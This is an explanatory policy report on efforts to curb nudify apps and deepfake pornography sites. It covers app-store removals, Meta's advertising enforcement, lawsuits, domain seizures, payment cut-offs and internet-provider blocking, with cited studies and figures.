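People can often find nudify apps using only a search engine. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026), a study of the technologies behind fake intimate images, found that searches on Google, Yahoo and Bing each led to such apps within the first 20 results.

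Other customers find nudify apps through recommendations. *It Takes a Forum* (2026) examined six Reddit communities and found 3,683 posts that mentioned a commercial nudify app. In one community, these made up 41.5% of all posts. About two thirds of the users who mentioned an app also posted a referral link, which typically rewards the person who shares it. Most of the ten busiest promoters advertised more than one app, so if one service closes, they can send the same audience to another.

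### Legal orders and informal pressure

Some governments can order these companies to act. Australia's Online Safety Act lets the eSafety Commissioner order an app store to remove an app, or a search engine to remove a link. These orders are for the most serious material, such as child sexual exploitation material, and generally come after someone has ignored an earlier removal notice. In Britain, Ofcom has to ask a court for business disruption measures, which can cover app stores and search engines. A company that disobeys an order risks a penalty, but it can challenge the order in court.

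Informal pressure includes letters, press reports and threats of regulation. On 1 April 2026, US senator Jon Ossoff asked Apple how many nudify apps it had found in its store, how many used Apple's sign-in system and what it had done about them. His office's *Letter to Apple re Nudify Apps* (2026) requested answers by 1 May to help him consider legislation. The letter did not oblige Apple to remove anything.

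Companies can respond to this kind of pressure much faster than regulators can complete a formal case. In January 2026 Google removed 31 apps within hours of telling the broadcaster CNBC that it was reviewing them. Ofcom took about six months to investigate and fine Itai Tech. But somebody outside these companies has to find the apps first, and the companies decide how much to explain.

### What Apple and Google removed

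The Tech Transparency Project, an American watchdog group, prompted Google's January removals. It had searched Google Play and Apple's App Store for words such as "nudify" and "undress" and tested the apps with AI-generated pictures of women who don't exist. In *Nudify Apps Widely Available in Apple and Google App Stores*, the group identified 64 apps that could show women naked or in minimal clothing. Google Play had 55 of them and Apple's store had 47, with 38 in both.

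The analytics firm AppMagic put their combined downloads at 705 million and their lifetime revenue at $117 million. Apple and Google take up to 30% of purchases inside apps, so their share could have been as much as $35 million:

$117 million × 0.30 ≈ $35 million

The Tech Transparency Project suspects that this income makes the companies less vigilant. The income seems a weak motive for two companies that each earn hundreds of billions of dollars a year, and the cost of testing every app thoroughly is probably a bigger reason.

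The download figure is also a poor measure of the amount of abuse. Many of the apps are general photo editors or face-swapping tools, and most of their users may never have used them to undress anyone. The group also counted apps that put women in bikinis. Store rules may forbid this, but some laws on intimate images may not.

Apple said it had removed 28 of the apps, although the Tech Transparency Project counted 27. Apple also warned other developers that they risked removal. It later restored two of the 28, according to TechYes.

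*Apple and Google Are Steering Users to Nudify Apps* describes a narrower test the group ran in the spring. The group entered seven search terms in each store and tested the top ten results for each term. About 40% of the apps could undress women or show them scantily clad.

| Check by the Tech Transparency Project | Store | Apps that could undress women | Apps removed afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
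| January 2026, broad search | Apple | 47 | 27 or 28, two of them later restored |
| January 2026, broad search | Google | 55 | 31 |
| April 2026, top ten results for seven terms | Apple | 18 of 46 tested | 15 |
| April 2026, top ten results for seven terms | Google | 20 of 49 tested | 7, with a review continuing |

The April removals may include apps that the group found through the stores' suggested searches, so they may not all be among the 18 and 20. The group also searched differently each time, so the drop from 47 to 18 does not show that Apple had fewer nudify apps by April. Someone who typed "undress" three months after the first removals could still find a working tool near the top of the results.

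The stores were also promoting some of these apps. In three of the Apple searches, the first result was an advertisement for an app that could make nudes. Google showed a row of sponsored apps, one of which offered to turn a woman's portrait into a scene of "forced sex". Apple's autocomplete suggestions led to nine more nudify apps, and Google's led to two. Apple and Google could fix this by refusing to sell advertisements for such search terms or suggest them to users, which would be easier than inspecting every app. Meta already shows no results for "nudify" and "undress" on Facebook and Instagram.

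Removal counts leave out developers who fix their apps. When the Tech Transparency Project retested three apps that had produced nudes in January, none produced them again, though all three would still put the woman pictured in a bikini. The group used similar requests both times, so different wording might still have produced nudes. A Polish developer strengthened the filters on its Android app after the group contacted it. For developers like these, a warning may work better than removal, because their customers keep a safer app and have less reason to look for another.

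### Why X and Grok stayed in the stores

On 9 January 2026, Senators Ron Wyden, Ed Markey and Ben Ray Luján wrote to Apple and Google asking them to remove two much larger apps, X and Grok. The letter had no legal force. According to the Office of Senator Wyden's *Wyden, Markey and Lujan Urge Apple and Google to Remove X*, the senators warned that inaction would undermine the companies' claims, "in public and in court", that their stores are safer than direct downloads. Apple and Google use those claims to defend their control over how people get apps.

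Neither company removed X or Grok, and for three months Apple appeared to have done nothing. Then NBC News obtained Apple's reply to the senators. MacTech's *Apple threatened to remove Grok from the App Store over sexualized deepfakes* (2026) quotes the letter, in which Apple said X had "substantially resolved its violations" but Grok still broke the rules. Apple rejected an update to Grok and told the developer it could remove the app unless the developer made more changes. The Next Web's *Apple secretly threatened to pull Grok from the App Store* reports that Apple approved a later version.

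Apple removed more than half of the nudify apps on the Tech Transparency Project's list within days, but it gave Grok a private warning and more than one chance to comply. Size probably explains much of the difference, since removing an app with so many users would have started a public fight with Elon Musk. But size can't be the whole explanation, because Apple also warned some small developers first.

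Apple's threat seems to have had some effect. MacRumors' *Apple Threatened to Pull Grok From App Store Over Sexualized Images* (2026) notes that users could easily bypass some of Grok's early restrictions. By the April tests, the Grok app refused to undress women on both iPhones and Android phones. Several regulators were also investigating and two countries had blocked Grok, so the change can't be attributed to Apple alone. But Apple rejected a specific version and approved another only after more changes, which is fairly direct evidence of its influence. A large company that wants to stay in the store has more to lose from removal than a small developer who can submit another app.

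Apple's pressure on the Grok app did not fix every product that used xAI's technology. In the same April tests, a small app in Apple's store that sent photos to xAI returned a topless image. Its developer said they "had no idea" Grok could produce such extreme content, and tightened the settings. xAI had apparently restricted its own app more than the service it sold to other developers.

### Removing links from search results

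If the Argentine nudify service doesn't comply with eSafety's direction, the regulator may ask search engines to remove it from their results, according to the CADE Project's *Australia orders AI nudify platform to strengthen child protection measures*. This has the advantage of not requiring the operator's cooperation.

A delisted site would stay online. Regular customers could still type its address or follow a link from a forum, so delisting should affect newcomers more. Delisting can't directly reduce traffic by more than the share of visitors who arrive through search. Neither eSafety nor the search companies appear to have published that share for nudify services, or any figures from before and after a delisting.

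Google lets victims ask it to remove fake explicit images of themselves from its search results, and in 2024 it began to demote sites with many such removals. Google said that changes it made that year had reduced exposure to explicit images by more than 70% in searches for fakes of a named person. This is the company's own figure, and it concerns published images rather than the tools that make them.

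### Meta's lawsuit against the maker of CrushAI

Advertising brings in people who weren't looking for a nudify tool. Quartz's *Meta sues AI-powered 'nudify' app* reports that thousands of advertisements for one such app, CrushAI, got past Meta's moderation in early January 2025, and that Senator Dick Durbin wrote to Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, in February.

That June, Meta sued Joy Timeline HK Limited, the company behind CrushAI, in Hong Kong, where it is based. Meta accused the company of placing more than 87,000 advertisements that broke Meta's rules, as Duffy (2025) reported in *Meta sues Joy Timeline HK over alleged abuse of ad rules*. Indicator, which had followed CrushAI for a year, found that the network used dozens of web domains and hundreds of advertiser accounts. Its advertisements often contained little or no nudity, which made them harder for Meta's software to recognise.

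In *Taking Action Against 'Nudify' Apps* (2025), Meta said the suit was meant to stop the company from advertising CrushAI on its platforms. Even a complete victory would therefore leave CrushAI online and free to advertise elsewhere. But a private lawsuit has one advantage over a foreign regulator's fine, because a Hong Kong court can enforce its own judgment against a Hong Kong company.

Neither Meta nor the press appears to have reported an outcome of the suit. The day before Meta announced it, Indicator found 13 active advertisements for a CrushAI site and more than 100 for other nudify services. Meta removed them after Indicator sent it the links.

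Meta also announced measures that didn't depend on the court. It had built software to detect these advertisements even when they contain no nudity, and had broken up four networks of accounts since the start of the year. Between late March and mid-June 2025 it gave other technology companies more than 3,800 web addresses of nudify apps and sites through Lantern, an information-sharing programme for child safety. Sharing the addresses could limit displacement, because an advertiser removed from Facebook will probably try another platform.

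### Advertisements after the lawsuit

More than a year later, Indicator's *Meta ran at least 11,000 ads for AI nudifiers this year* counted at least 11,336 ads on Meta's platforms between February and September 2026. Meta eventually removed 85.7% of them. That percentage makes its enforcement look better than it was, because an ad can bring in customers for days before Meta removes it. The number of people who saw each ad before its removal would be a better measure.

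Just over half of the advertisements, 5,909, promoted domains or publishers that Indicator had already reported to Meta. Meta could have checked these against a list, although a new advertiser with an innocent-looking video may be hard to detect. The total number of advertisements can't be compared with the 87,000 in the lawsuit, which came from Meta's own records of one network.

The Tech Transparency Project found a possible reason for the weak enforcement. Chinese companies generally buy Meta ads through a small group of Meta-approved agencies. In *Meta's Chinese Partner Behind Deluge of Nudify Ads* (July 2026), the project traced more than 7,600 ads for working nudify apps to 43 Facebook pages that named one of these agencies, GatherOne, as advertiser and payer. Meta removed an ad from another GatherOne-linked page under its policy on child sexual exploitation, abuse and nudity, then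 let the page run 340 more.

According to internal documents that Reuters obtained, Meta did not act immediately when its systems flagged ads from these agencies. Meta calculated that about 19% of its Chinese revenue, more than $3 billion, came from ads for scams, illegal gambling, pornography and other banned content. Nudify services can account for only part of that sum. Still, Meta would risk far more income by enforcing its rules against its agencies than Apple and Google would by removing the apps in the January report.

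Meta says it takes "aggressive steps" against nudify apps and can fine advertisers or close their accounts. GatherOne told the Tech Transparency Project after publication that it had stopped accepting new advertising accounts for nudify, face-swap and AI girlfriend services, but that doesn't cover the accounts it already had.

Many of the Facebook pages appeared to belong to invented people, but the researchers could identify GatherOne because the EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to disclose who pays for advertisements. The disclosure rule led them to a company with an office and a valuable relationship with Meta, though it did not by itself remove any advertisements.

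Some of the advertisements probably broke the law as well as Meta's rules. In September 2026 the Tech Transparency Project reported 332 advertisements that contained AI-generated sexual abuse images of children, some made from photos of real children. Meta took days to remove them, according to Ars Technica's *This is the AI men actually use* (2026).

### Browser sites, disguised apps and new names

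App stores cannot control a service that works in a web browser. Mantzarlis and Shultz checked ten nudify websites in December 2026, and the sites' 38 million monthly visits would continue even if Apple and Google removed every nudify app. Technology companies can still refuse to let these sites use their sign-in systems, which is why Ossoff asked Apple about its system. Losing this option would make registration less convenient, but a site can ask for an email address instead.

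Other services look like ordinary photo editors. *Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI* (2026) describes inpainting, in which a model fills in a selected part of a picture. Photo editors use it to remove unwanted objects, but it can also replace clothes with a naked body. An app store employee who reads only the app's description cannot tell whether the app blocks that use.

Researchers at Cornell and Georgetown universities tested 155 face-swapping apps from Apple's and Google's app stores. beSpacific's *Most faceswap apps in Apple and Google stores* (2026) reports that 109 could put a person's face on a nude body and 16 more refused only some attempts. The other 30 apparently refused every attempt, so a face-swapping app can block nudes and still work. Many developers wrote harmless-sounding store descriptions while advertising to people who wanted nudes, including on pornography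 sites. Apple and Google could catch more of these apps by running the researchers' test before approving an app and checking how its developer advertises elsewhere.

Apps can also return after leaving a store. One disappeared from Google Play in 2026 and returned with a mature rating that mentioned "partial nudity". The Tokyo developer's app stayed in Apple's store but changed its name and raised its age limit. Meta says nudify advertisers quickly create new domain names to replace those it blocks. The Tech Transparency Project didn't count how many of the apps removed in January had returned by April, under the same name or another, so it is unknown how often removed apps return overall.

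### Removing lawful apps without a hearing

A good argument against relying on app stores is that officials can use the same kind of informal pressure to remove lawful apps that senators use to stop fake nudes. In their own press release, the three senators complained that Apple and Google had been slow to act on Grok but quick to remove apps that let people lawfully report immigration enforcement, after pressure from the Department of Homeland Security. A developer removed from both stores would lose access to most phone users and may never get a hearing.

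In 2024 the US Supreme Court ruled unanimously that officials may not coerce private companies into punishing speech for them. This gives app developers some protection, but they would have to prove coercion, which is difficult when the store says it was only applying its own rules.

Nudify apps are arguably an easier case than apps for political activity. Anyone can test one by uploading an artificial photo and seeing whether the app undresses the person, and a tool that does this can harm someone who never agreed to the store's terms. The test works well for apps that make nudes on request, but less well for borderline apps. A lawyer for one face-swapping app told the Tech Transparency Project that Google had investigated the app after the January report and found it "in full compliance". The lawyer described its bikini templates as entertainment and parody.

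Developers whose apps are removed need to know which rule the store says they broke, and they need a way to appeal. The Digital Services Act already requires large app stores to give reasons for removals in the EU and to handle complaints. Other governments could require the same and let a store suspend an app while it hears the appeal. A nudify app would then stop gaining customers during the appeal, and the developer of a lawful app could still get it reinstated.

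## Cutting off hosting, domain names and payments

A nudify site that has lost its app and its advertisements can keep operating as long as it has a host, a domain name, usually some protection against attacks, and a way to take payments. Prosecutors, regulators and campaigners have pressed providers of all these services to drop abusive sites. A site can often replace its host or domain name within days. Losing card payments has done more lasting damage, although most of the evidence concerns sellers of counterfeit drugs and software.

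### What happens when a supplier withdraws

When a host closes a customer's account, the site goes offline immediately. The operator may need only a few hours to restore it on another host from a recent backup, but without one may lose it permanently. Nudify sites need powerful chips to make the images, but they can send customers' photos to a model running on someone else's computers, so the website itself is easy to move.

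Many sites put a traffic-protection company, often Cloudflare, between their visitors and their host. Cloudflare receives each request, filters out attacks and passes the rest on, which also hides the host's identity. If Cloudflare drops a site, the files stay on the host's server, but attackers can then flood that server with junk traffic until it fails, and campaigners can find out which host to complain to. Other companies sell similar protection, though a small one may not withstand a large attack.

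A domain name depends on two companies. The registrar sells the name and manages the customer's account, and the registry keeps the master list of all names with a particular ending, such as .com. An operator in a dispute with its registrar may be able to move the name to another registrar, but no registrar can restore a name that the registry has redirected.

An operator whose domain name is suspended can buy another for a few dollars, but will lose some visitors who knew the old one. ISD's *Mapping the Nudify Tools Ecosystem* (2026) found that 52.4% of traffic to ten leading nudify websites came from direct visits, typically people typing the address or using a bookmark. Another 25% came from search engines, which need time to rank a new address.

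Nudify sites can do without sign-in buttons more easily. In 2024 the magazine Wired found Google's button on 16 of these sites. After Wired contacted them, Discord and Apple closed developer accounts linked to sites in the investigation, according to Novaknown's *Cloudflare, Google and Proton Helped Keep 38 Deepfake-Abuse Sites Running* (2026). The practice continued after the closures, and Indicator's *AI nudifiers continue to reach millions and make millions* found Google sign-in on 53 of 85 nudify sites.

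A site can take card payments only if several companies agree to serve it. A payment processor handles the transaction, a bank holds the site's merchant account, and a card network such as Visa connects that bank with the customer's. The network can penalise a bank that accepts illegal business, and banks share lists of merchants they have dropped. An operator who loses an account therefore has to persuade another bank to take the risk.

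A platform that takes cryptocurrency doesn't need a merchant's bank. But most customers don't own any cryptocurrency, so they have to buy it first, typically by card from a company that has its own bank and regulator.

### Which companies supply the deepfake sites

Sarah Morgan and Sophie Nightingale of Lancaster University and Hany Farid of Dartmouth College studied which companies keep deepfake sites running. Their paper, *The Backbone of Abuse*, appeared in the *Journal of Online Trust and Safety* on 30 September 2026. Between 5 February and 19 March, they collected 400 web addresses through keyword searches and Google Alerts. Of these, 88 hosted AI-made intimate images of people who had not consented, and 38 of those were dedicated to such images. The rest of the 400 included gambling, travel and cooking sites that had used the same keywords to rank higher in search results.

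The researchers then used public web-analysis tools to identify the suppliers. These are the results for the 38 dedicated sites, as Novaknown reports them:

| Supplier | Service | How often it appeared |
|---|---|---|
| Cloudflare | Directing web addresses to sites | 34 of 39 identifications |
| Cloudflare | Hosting | 33 of 43 identifications |
| Cloudflare | Content delivery | 34 of 54 identifications |
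| Google | Security certificates | 31 of 38 sites |
| Google | Advertising | 20 of 40 identifications |
| Namecheap | Domain registration | 13 of 38 sites |
| Proton Mail | Email | 6 of 19 identifications |
| WordPress | Software for managing content | 24 of 27 identifications |

Some totals exceed 38 because a site can use two suppliers for the same service, and others are below 38 because the tools did not always find a supplier.

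The estimate of Cloudflare's share of the hosting is probably too high. *Cloudflare hides the hosting company*, an analysis by the data firm Dataprovider.com, explains that a site behind Cloudflare's protection can appear to be hosted by Cloudflare when its files are stored elsewhere. The count of 31 certificates from Google may also overstate Google's role. A certificate lets a browser make an encrypted connection to a site, and Cloudflare automatically obtains certificates for its customers, often from Google, so some of the site operators may never have dealt with Google directly.

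WordPress disputed its place on the list. Its spokesperson said that WordPress.org distributes open-source software and doesn't host the sites that use it (Cole, 2026, *Internet Infrastructure Services Empower Deepfake Abuse, New Study Finds*). Farid replied that the separate WordPress.com does host sites. WordPress.com can close a customer's account, but nobody can take back free software that someone has already installed.

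Cloudflare is also popular with ordinary websites. *Measuring the Consolidation of DNS and Web Hosting Providers* (2021) found that Cloudflare and Amazon together hosted more than 30% of popular domains. The deepfake sites appear to rely on Cloudflare much more heavily, perhaps because its basic protection is free and hides their hosts. Nudify services look similar, as Amazon or Cloudflare provided hosting or content delivery for 62 of the 85 sites in Indicator's sample.

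This concentration means that Cloudflare could disrupt most of the 38 sites in a day, which no regulator could do by writing to 38 operators. But the sites might not stay down, because many of them probably chose Cloudflare for convenience, and its competitors would welcome most customers. The sample consists of sites that researchers could find through ordinary searches, mostly ones with pictures of celebrities, so it is less likely to include operators who expect trouble and avoid well-known suppliers.

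The researchers want suppliers to drop these sites, and Morgan suggests that charities and governments verify the addresses and share them with the companies. Google told Cole that it couldn't investigate without the specific domains. The researchers could send Google the list privately, since publishing it would advertise the sites. Google could also repeat the searches itself. Cloudflare, Proton and Namecheap did not answer Cole's questions.

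### British orders against suppliers

In Britain, Ofcom can ask a court to make a site's suppliers withdraw their services. Section 144 of the *Online Safety Act 2023*, in force since January 2024, creates this business disruption measure, called a service restriction order. A separate kind of order restricts access to the site.

Ofcom has to show that the provider broke an enforceable requirement and is still breaking it. It also has to prove one of four other things:

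- The provider has ignored changes that a final decision ordered.
- The provider has not paid a penalty, and the decision that imposed it ordered no changes.
- The provider would probably ignore an order to change.
- The circumstances or the risk of harm justify going to court without waiting for the usual steps.

An unpaid fine is not enough for an order under section 144 if the breach has ended, so a site that blocks British visitors and then ignores its fine is unlikely to face one.

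The order can bind any business that helps to provide the service, directly or indirectly, or that displays or promotes its content. The Act's examples are payment services, search engines, social platforms and advertising technology. The general definition seems wide enough to include hosts and registrars, though the Act doesn't list them as examples. The judge must find the order appropriate for preventing harm to people in the UK and proportionate to the risk, and consider the rights of the site, its suppliers and its British users. The order can force a supplier to end a contract, and it must have an expiry date.

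An order can bind suppliers outside the UK. A small foreign host could ignore it as easily as the site ignored Ofcom, but companies that do business in the UK, such as Google or Visa, would have good reason to obey.

Section 144 has two weaknesses against nudify services. First, an order must, as far as possible, affect only the site's operation for UK users. A payment firm might therefore refuse British cards but keep serving foreign customers, who could still upload photos of British women. Second, an order depends on a breach of the *Online Safety Act*, and the duty Ofcom has enforced against nudify sites is the duty to check ages. A site with good age checks could commit the new crime of supplying a nudify tool without giving Ofcom grounds for an order.

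Ofcom does not appear to have announced a service restriction order by early December 2026, so there are no results to assess. According to Guido Fawkes, three fined services were still running unchanged in October, and they would be obvious candidates for an order. Even the possibility of an order may influence suppliers, because a payment firm that expects one has a reason to drop the customer first.

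### Using suppliers to identify operators

A supplier can help a government even if it never cuts off a platform, because it may know who the customer is. In August 2024 David Chiu, San Francisco's city attorney, sued the operators of 16 nudify websites, many of whom had hidden their names. Chiu's office traced some of them by contacting the search and payment companies the sites used, according to ABC7 News' *SF shuts down 10 of the world's most-visited websites*.

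One of the companies, Briver LLC, agreed to pay $100,000 and accepted a permanent injunction against running such sites, according to the San Francisco City Attorney's *City Attorney shuts down 10 websites that create nonconsensual deepfake pornography* (2025). The penalty is somewhat larger than the £55,000 Itai Tech paid Ofcom. The injunction also covers Briver's owners, so they can't simply start again under another company name.

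Chiu said in an interview with Mantzarlis (2026), in *San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 22 AI nudifiers*, that by February 2026 the city had served eight defendants and settled with two, and that 11 sites had shut down, at least in California. Some of those sites may have blocked only that state. Chiu also expected default judgments, which courts give against defendants who don't respond, against three companies. One was Itai Tech, which had paid its British fine only weeks earlier. It was on the British companies register and may have seen less reason to worry about a Californian court.

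### Seizing domain names

US prosecutors can seize a site's domain name without the cooperation of its operator or registrar. In June 2026, federal agents seized CFAKE.com and SOCFAKE.com, which carried fake sexual images of female politicians, journalists, athletes and other public figures. It was the first domain seizure under the Take It Down Act, according to *United States Seizes Domain Names Publishing Nude Digital Forgeries of Famous Women* (U.S. Attorney's Office, District of New Jersey).

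A federal judge issued the warrant after finding probable cause that the domains were being used to commit crimes under the Act. When the victim is an adult, the Act requires harm or an intent to harm, so investigators had interviewed a woman who said the images were forged and had caused her psychological harm. TechSpot's *Justice Department seizes websites that published deepfake nudes of famous women* (2026) adds that the Act allows the forfeiture of property that helped someone commit the offence, in this case the domain names. The seizure was practical because an American company, Verisign, runs the .com registry, so American courts can reach any .com name wherever its owner lives. A site whose address ends in another country's code may be out of their reach.

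The French part of the operation was at least as important, because redirecting the domain names did not erase the site's files. Italian police had reported the site to the Americans, who gathered evidence and shared it with France. The three countries used the Budapest Convention's procedures for preserving, producing and seizing electronic evidence, according to the Council of Europe's *Domain names publishing nude digital forgeries of famous women seized*. French police then arrested a 47-year-old man in Nice, whom prosecutors accuse of being an administrator of the site.

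CyberScoop's *US, France, and Italian authorities shut down massive deepfake porn site* reports that French investigators counted 300,000 images and 7,000 videos of 14,000 people, with about 200,000 user accounts and 4 million views a month. They also found just over $48,000 in the cryptocurrency Ethereum, which they said came from advertising. The suspect was due to stand trial on 7 July on charges that carry up to seven years in prison.

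There appear to be no reports that the site has returned. This is encouraging but only weak evidence that it is gone, because a copy under an unfamiliar name could go unnoticed for some time. The arrest may have done more than the seizure to keep the site down, since an administrator who is free and has a backup can buy another domain.

Search results can also outlast a site. In *Who Gets Deepfaked?*, Shultz (2026) found 47 records from a large deepfake domain still in Google's results more than a month after the domain was seized. These links no longer open the images, but they may still connect a woman's name with deepfake pornography. Prosecutors could ask search engines to remove a domain's results on the day they seize it.

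Manhattan's District Attorney also seized 12 domains in September. The sites carried deepfake videos of more than 1,200 people, and at least one let users make their own. Bradbury (2026) warns in *12 celebrity deepfake websites seized by Manhattan DA* that operators can quickly move to other suppliers. Counting how many of the 12 sites reappear within a year would help show whether seizure works without an arrest.

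### MrDeepFakes and the forums that outlasted it

MrDeepFakes, once the largest site for deepfake pornography, closed on 5 May 2025. Its operators said that a "critical service provider" had permanently ended its service and that data had been lost. They did not name the provider or explain its decision. The House of Representatives had passed the Take It Down Act a week earlier, so the provider may have been worried about the legislation. It may equally have had a commercial reason, or been responding to journalists who were investigating the site.

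Losing one supplier seems to have been enough to close MrDeepFakes permanently because the site also lost its data. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) tests whether the closure and the new law reduced deepfake activity elsewhere. It tracks 4chan and two unnamed pornography forums from November 2024 to September 2025.

For each forum, the researchers estimated how much deepfake activity there would have been without the closure and the law. They based this estimate, called a synthetic control, on posts in the same forum's other pornographic categories. Simply comparing deepfake posts before and after May would have been misleading, because traffic to the forums might have been changing anyway. If the closure and the law had deterred people, deepfake posts should have fallen below the estimate.

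Instead they stayed at or above it on all three forums. The researchers found lasting increases in posts and in requests for deepfakes, and concluded that users mostly moved. But the increase on one forum began before either event, so users moving can't explain all of it. AI tools were also improving quickly in 2025, which would have raised deepfake posts relative to other pornography even if MrDeepFakes had survived. And since MrDeepFakes' own posts stopped, growth on three other forums doesn't by itself prove that the total rose. The study is much better evidence that users weren't deterred than of how many moved.

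The British online safety charity SWGfL welcomed the closure of MrDeepFakes but called it "only one small brick removed from a towering wall". The two unnamed forums were already larger. One had 104,418 posts in its deepfake section, while an earlier count found 48,734 on all of MrDeepFakes. After the best-known site closed, its users still had familiar forums to go to.

#### Kiwi Farms after 2022

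The best study of what happens when several suppliers stop serving a platform is about a harassment forum rather than an AI service. Cloudflare dropped Kiwi Farms in September 2022, after a public campaign over the forum's abuse of transgender people, and other companies also cut it off. In *No Easy Way Out*, Anh Vu, Alice Hutchings and Ross Anderson traced the effects through records of the forum's posts, its web traffic and related Telegram activity.

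Kiwi Farms suffered outages for several weeks. Some members moved to Telegram and others used the forum's alternative addresses. When the campaigners lost interest, the forum returned to its main address and many users came back. But posts, active users and traffic settled at about half their earlier level. Roughly 87% of casual users left, compared with about half of the core members.

If a nudify service lost its casual users in the same way, that might prevent a good deal of harm, since they probably include the teenagers who act on impulse. The comparison is imperfect, because forum members return for one another's company, while a nudify customer only needs a working tool and can find one at a competitor.

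Kiwi Farms was able to replace Cloudflare's service. *Cutting a Hydra's Head* (Yen, 2025) points out that the site stayed online on 18 November 2025, when a Cloudflare failure took down X, ChatGPT and many other sites.

### Why payments are harder to replace

Around 2010, researchers in California studied how people made money from spam. They collected three months of it, mapped the domains and hosts behind it, and placed more than 100 orders with the advertised shops to see which banks took the money. The sellers had a wide choice of hosts and registrars, but three banks handled the payments for 95% of the advertised drugs, replica goods and software.

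For a follow-up paper, *Priceless* (2012), Damon McCoy and colleagues kept buying from sellers of counterfeit drugs and software for two years. Meanwhile, brand owners made their own purchases and complained to the card networks, which pressured the banks into closing the sellers' accounts. Some sellers stopped trading or could no longer process orders reliably. Others found new banks or screened their customers to keep investigators out.

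Payments were harder to replace than hosting because far fewer companies would provide them. A host rents out a server in minutes and may never ask what it is for. A bank vets a merchant, can face penalties for the merchant's conduct, and may hold back part of its revenue for months to cover refunds. A seller whose account was closed could lose money it had already earned as well as future sales. The brand owners also kept making test purchases, which cost them very little compared with a lawsuit.

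An investigator working for a regulator could buy credits on a nudify site with a card, see which bank received the money and report this to the card network. Any image the investigator generates need not show a real person.

#### How nudify services get paid

The answer may be less clear for nudify sites than it was for pharmacies, because many of them no longer bill cards directly. According to ISD, they often display mainstream payment logos to reassure customers but route the money through cryptocurrency intermediaries. The customer's bank might then see only a cryptocurrency purchase. Indicator found that some sites took card payments through Coinbase, PayPal, Mercuryo or Telegram, either directly or via an intermediary called Luxury Fintech.

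This arrangement changes which companies can cut off payments, but some still can. Coinbase and PayPal are large regulated companies that can refuse a merchant, and a card network can ask why so many of a cryptocurrency seller's customers want the same nudify site. An operator who lost access to all these companies could still accept cryptocurrency from people who already own some. Many other customers would probably not bother to get cryptocurrency for an image that can cost as little as $1, but nobody appears to have published a nudify site's sales before and after it lost card payments.

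Cutting off customer payments also does little to a site that sells nothing. CFAKE earned its money from advertising, so the equivalent for such a site would be getting advertising networks to stop paying it.

#### Civitai's ban on models of real people

Civitai is a large website where people share AI image models, and most of its uses are lawful. But it used to host models that imitated real people, which users could combine with pornographic models to make sexual images of those people. Civitai's rules forbade such images even then, according to 404 Media's *Inside the AI Porn Marketplace Where Everything and Everyone Is for Sale*, but users made them anyway.

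In May 2025 Civitai lost its card processor and then banned all AI models of real people. It told users that new payment firms required the ban before they would continue talks. Payments were probably not the only reason, since the Take It Down Act became law the same week and Civitai also mentioned new legislation. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro cite Civitai as an example of a platform that turned to cryptocurrency after mainstream processors withdrew.

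Cryptocurrency kept some money coming in, but Civitai evidently didn't consider it an adequate replacement for card payments, since it still changed its rules. A business with many lawful customers wants to accept their cards. Civitai could also drop models of real people and keep most of its activity, whereas a nudify service that stopped processing images of real people would have nothing left to sell. The ban couldn't remove copies of models that people had already downloaded.

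### Whether suppliers should judge content

A judge approved the warrants against CFAKE, but Cloudflare dropped Kiwi Farms and card processors left Civitai under public or commercial pressure, without a court order. The supplier that left MrDeepFakes has never had to give its reasons.

Cloudflare has argued for years that a company like it should not decide which websites may exist, but it dropped the neo-Nazi site The Daily Stormer in 2017, the message board 8chan in 2019, and later Kiwi Farms. In 2022 it wrote that after the first two decisions, authoritarian governments had asked it far more often to stop protecting human rights groups, sometimes quoting its own reasoning. This is the company's account, but the danger is plausible because a dissident newspaper may depend on the same protection as a deepfake site.

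Infrastructure companies also have less precise tools. A social network can delete one image, but Cloudflare can only stop serving the whole site. In the study by Morgan and colleagues, 38 sites were dedicated to deepfakes, and cutting those off seems proportionate. The other 50 carried other material too, so cutting them off would also remove whatever was lawful. When a company withdraws protection from attacks, whether the site stays online depends partly on whether someone attacks it illegally.

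Critics reply that continuing to serve a site is also a decision. *Keeping the Lights On*, a report on Cloudflare's extremist customers by the American anti-hate organisation ADL, questions the company's content policies and how well it enforces them. In 2023, women who had been exploited by the Girls Do Porn trafficking ring asked Cloudflare to stop serving sites that carried videos of their abuse. Cloudflare answered that it had no "control over the content of websites using those services", according to Bot Mutiny's *Cloudflare, Google Serve Deepfake Abuse Sites* (2026). Cloudflare does not control the individual videos, but it can stop serving the sites, which is what the women asked it to do.

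In the first half of 2025, Cloudflare reported 1,475 terminations involving child sexual abuse material and no voluntary terminations of domains, according to Novaknown. These figures suggest that Cloudflare will cut off customers in large numbers, but only when it regards the law as settled. The law on nudify tools is more settled than it was, now that Britain has made supplying one a crime and the EU has banned such systems from its market. If the police or a regulator sent Cloudflare a notice identifying a particular site, Cloudflare would not have to judge the site alone, and the operator would have a decision to challenge in court.

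## Blocking a small site and how much use it stops

When neither an operator nor its suppliers will cooperate, a government can turn to its own country's internet providers to block access to the site. This needs no help from the operator, its host or another country. The site stays online but becomes harder to reach from the country that blocks it. British courts have ordered providers to block piracy sites since 2011, and economists have measured how users responded. Since January 2024, Ofcom has been able to seek similar orders under the *Online Safety Act 2023*. When it prepared to use this power against a suicide forum, the forum changed just enough to avoid being blocked.

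### How an internet provider blocks a site

A browser needs a site's numerical address to connect to it. It usually gets the address from a lookup server that the user's internet provider runs. To block the site, the provider sets this server to give no answer or to send the visitor to a warning page. *The Effect of Piracy Website Blocking on Consumer Behavior* (Danaher, Hersh and colleagues, 2020) describes British piracy blocks of this kind.

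Blocking by domain name lookup is inexpensive, but it misses people whose devices already use another company's lookup server. It also blocks everything under a domain name, including lawful material. In October 2024, Italy's anti-piracy system blocked a domain name that Google Drive uses to deliver files, and for several hours many Italians couldn't download their own documents.

A provider can instead discard all traffic to the site's numerical address, whichever lookup server the visitor used. The typical error is cutting off unrelated sites, because hundreds or thousands can share one address. In 2013 the Australian Securities and Investments Commission, a financial regulator, asked providers to block the address of a fraudulent investment site. The block also cut off about 1,200 other sites, including that of the Melbourne Free University, a volunteer group that runs public lectures.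 The regulator later told Parliament that another of its requests had affected about 250,000 sites. It said more than 99% of them had no substantial content, which could still leave around 1,000 that did. Address blocking would be particularly risky against nudify services, because many of them share Cloudflare's addresses with ordinary businesses.

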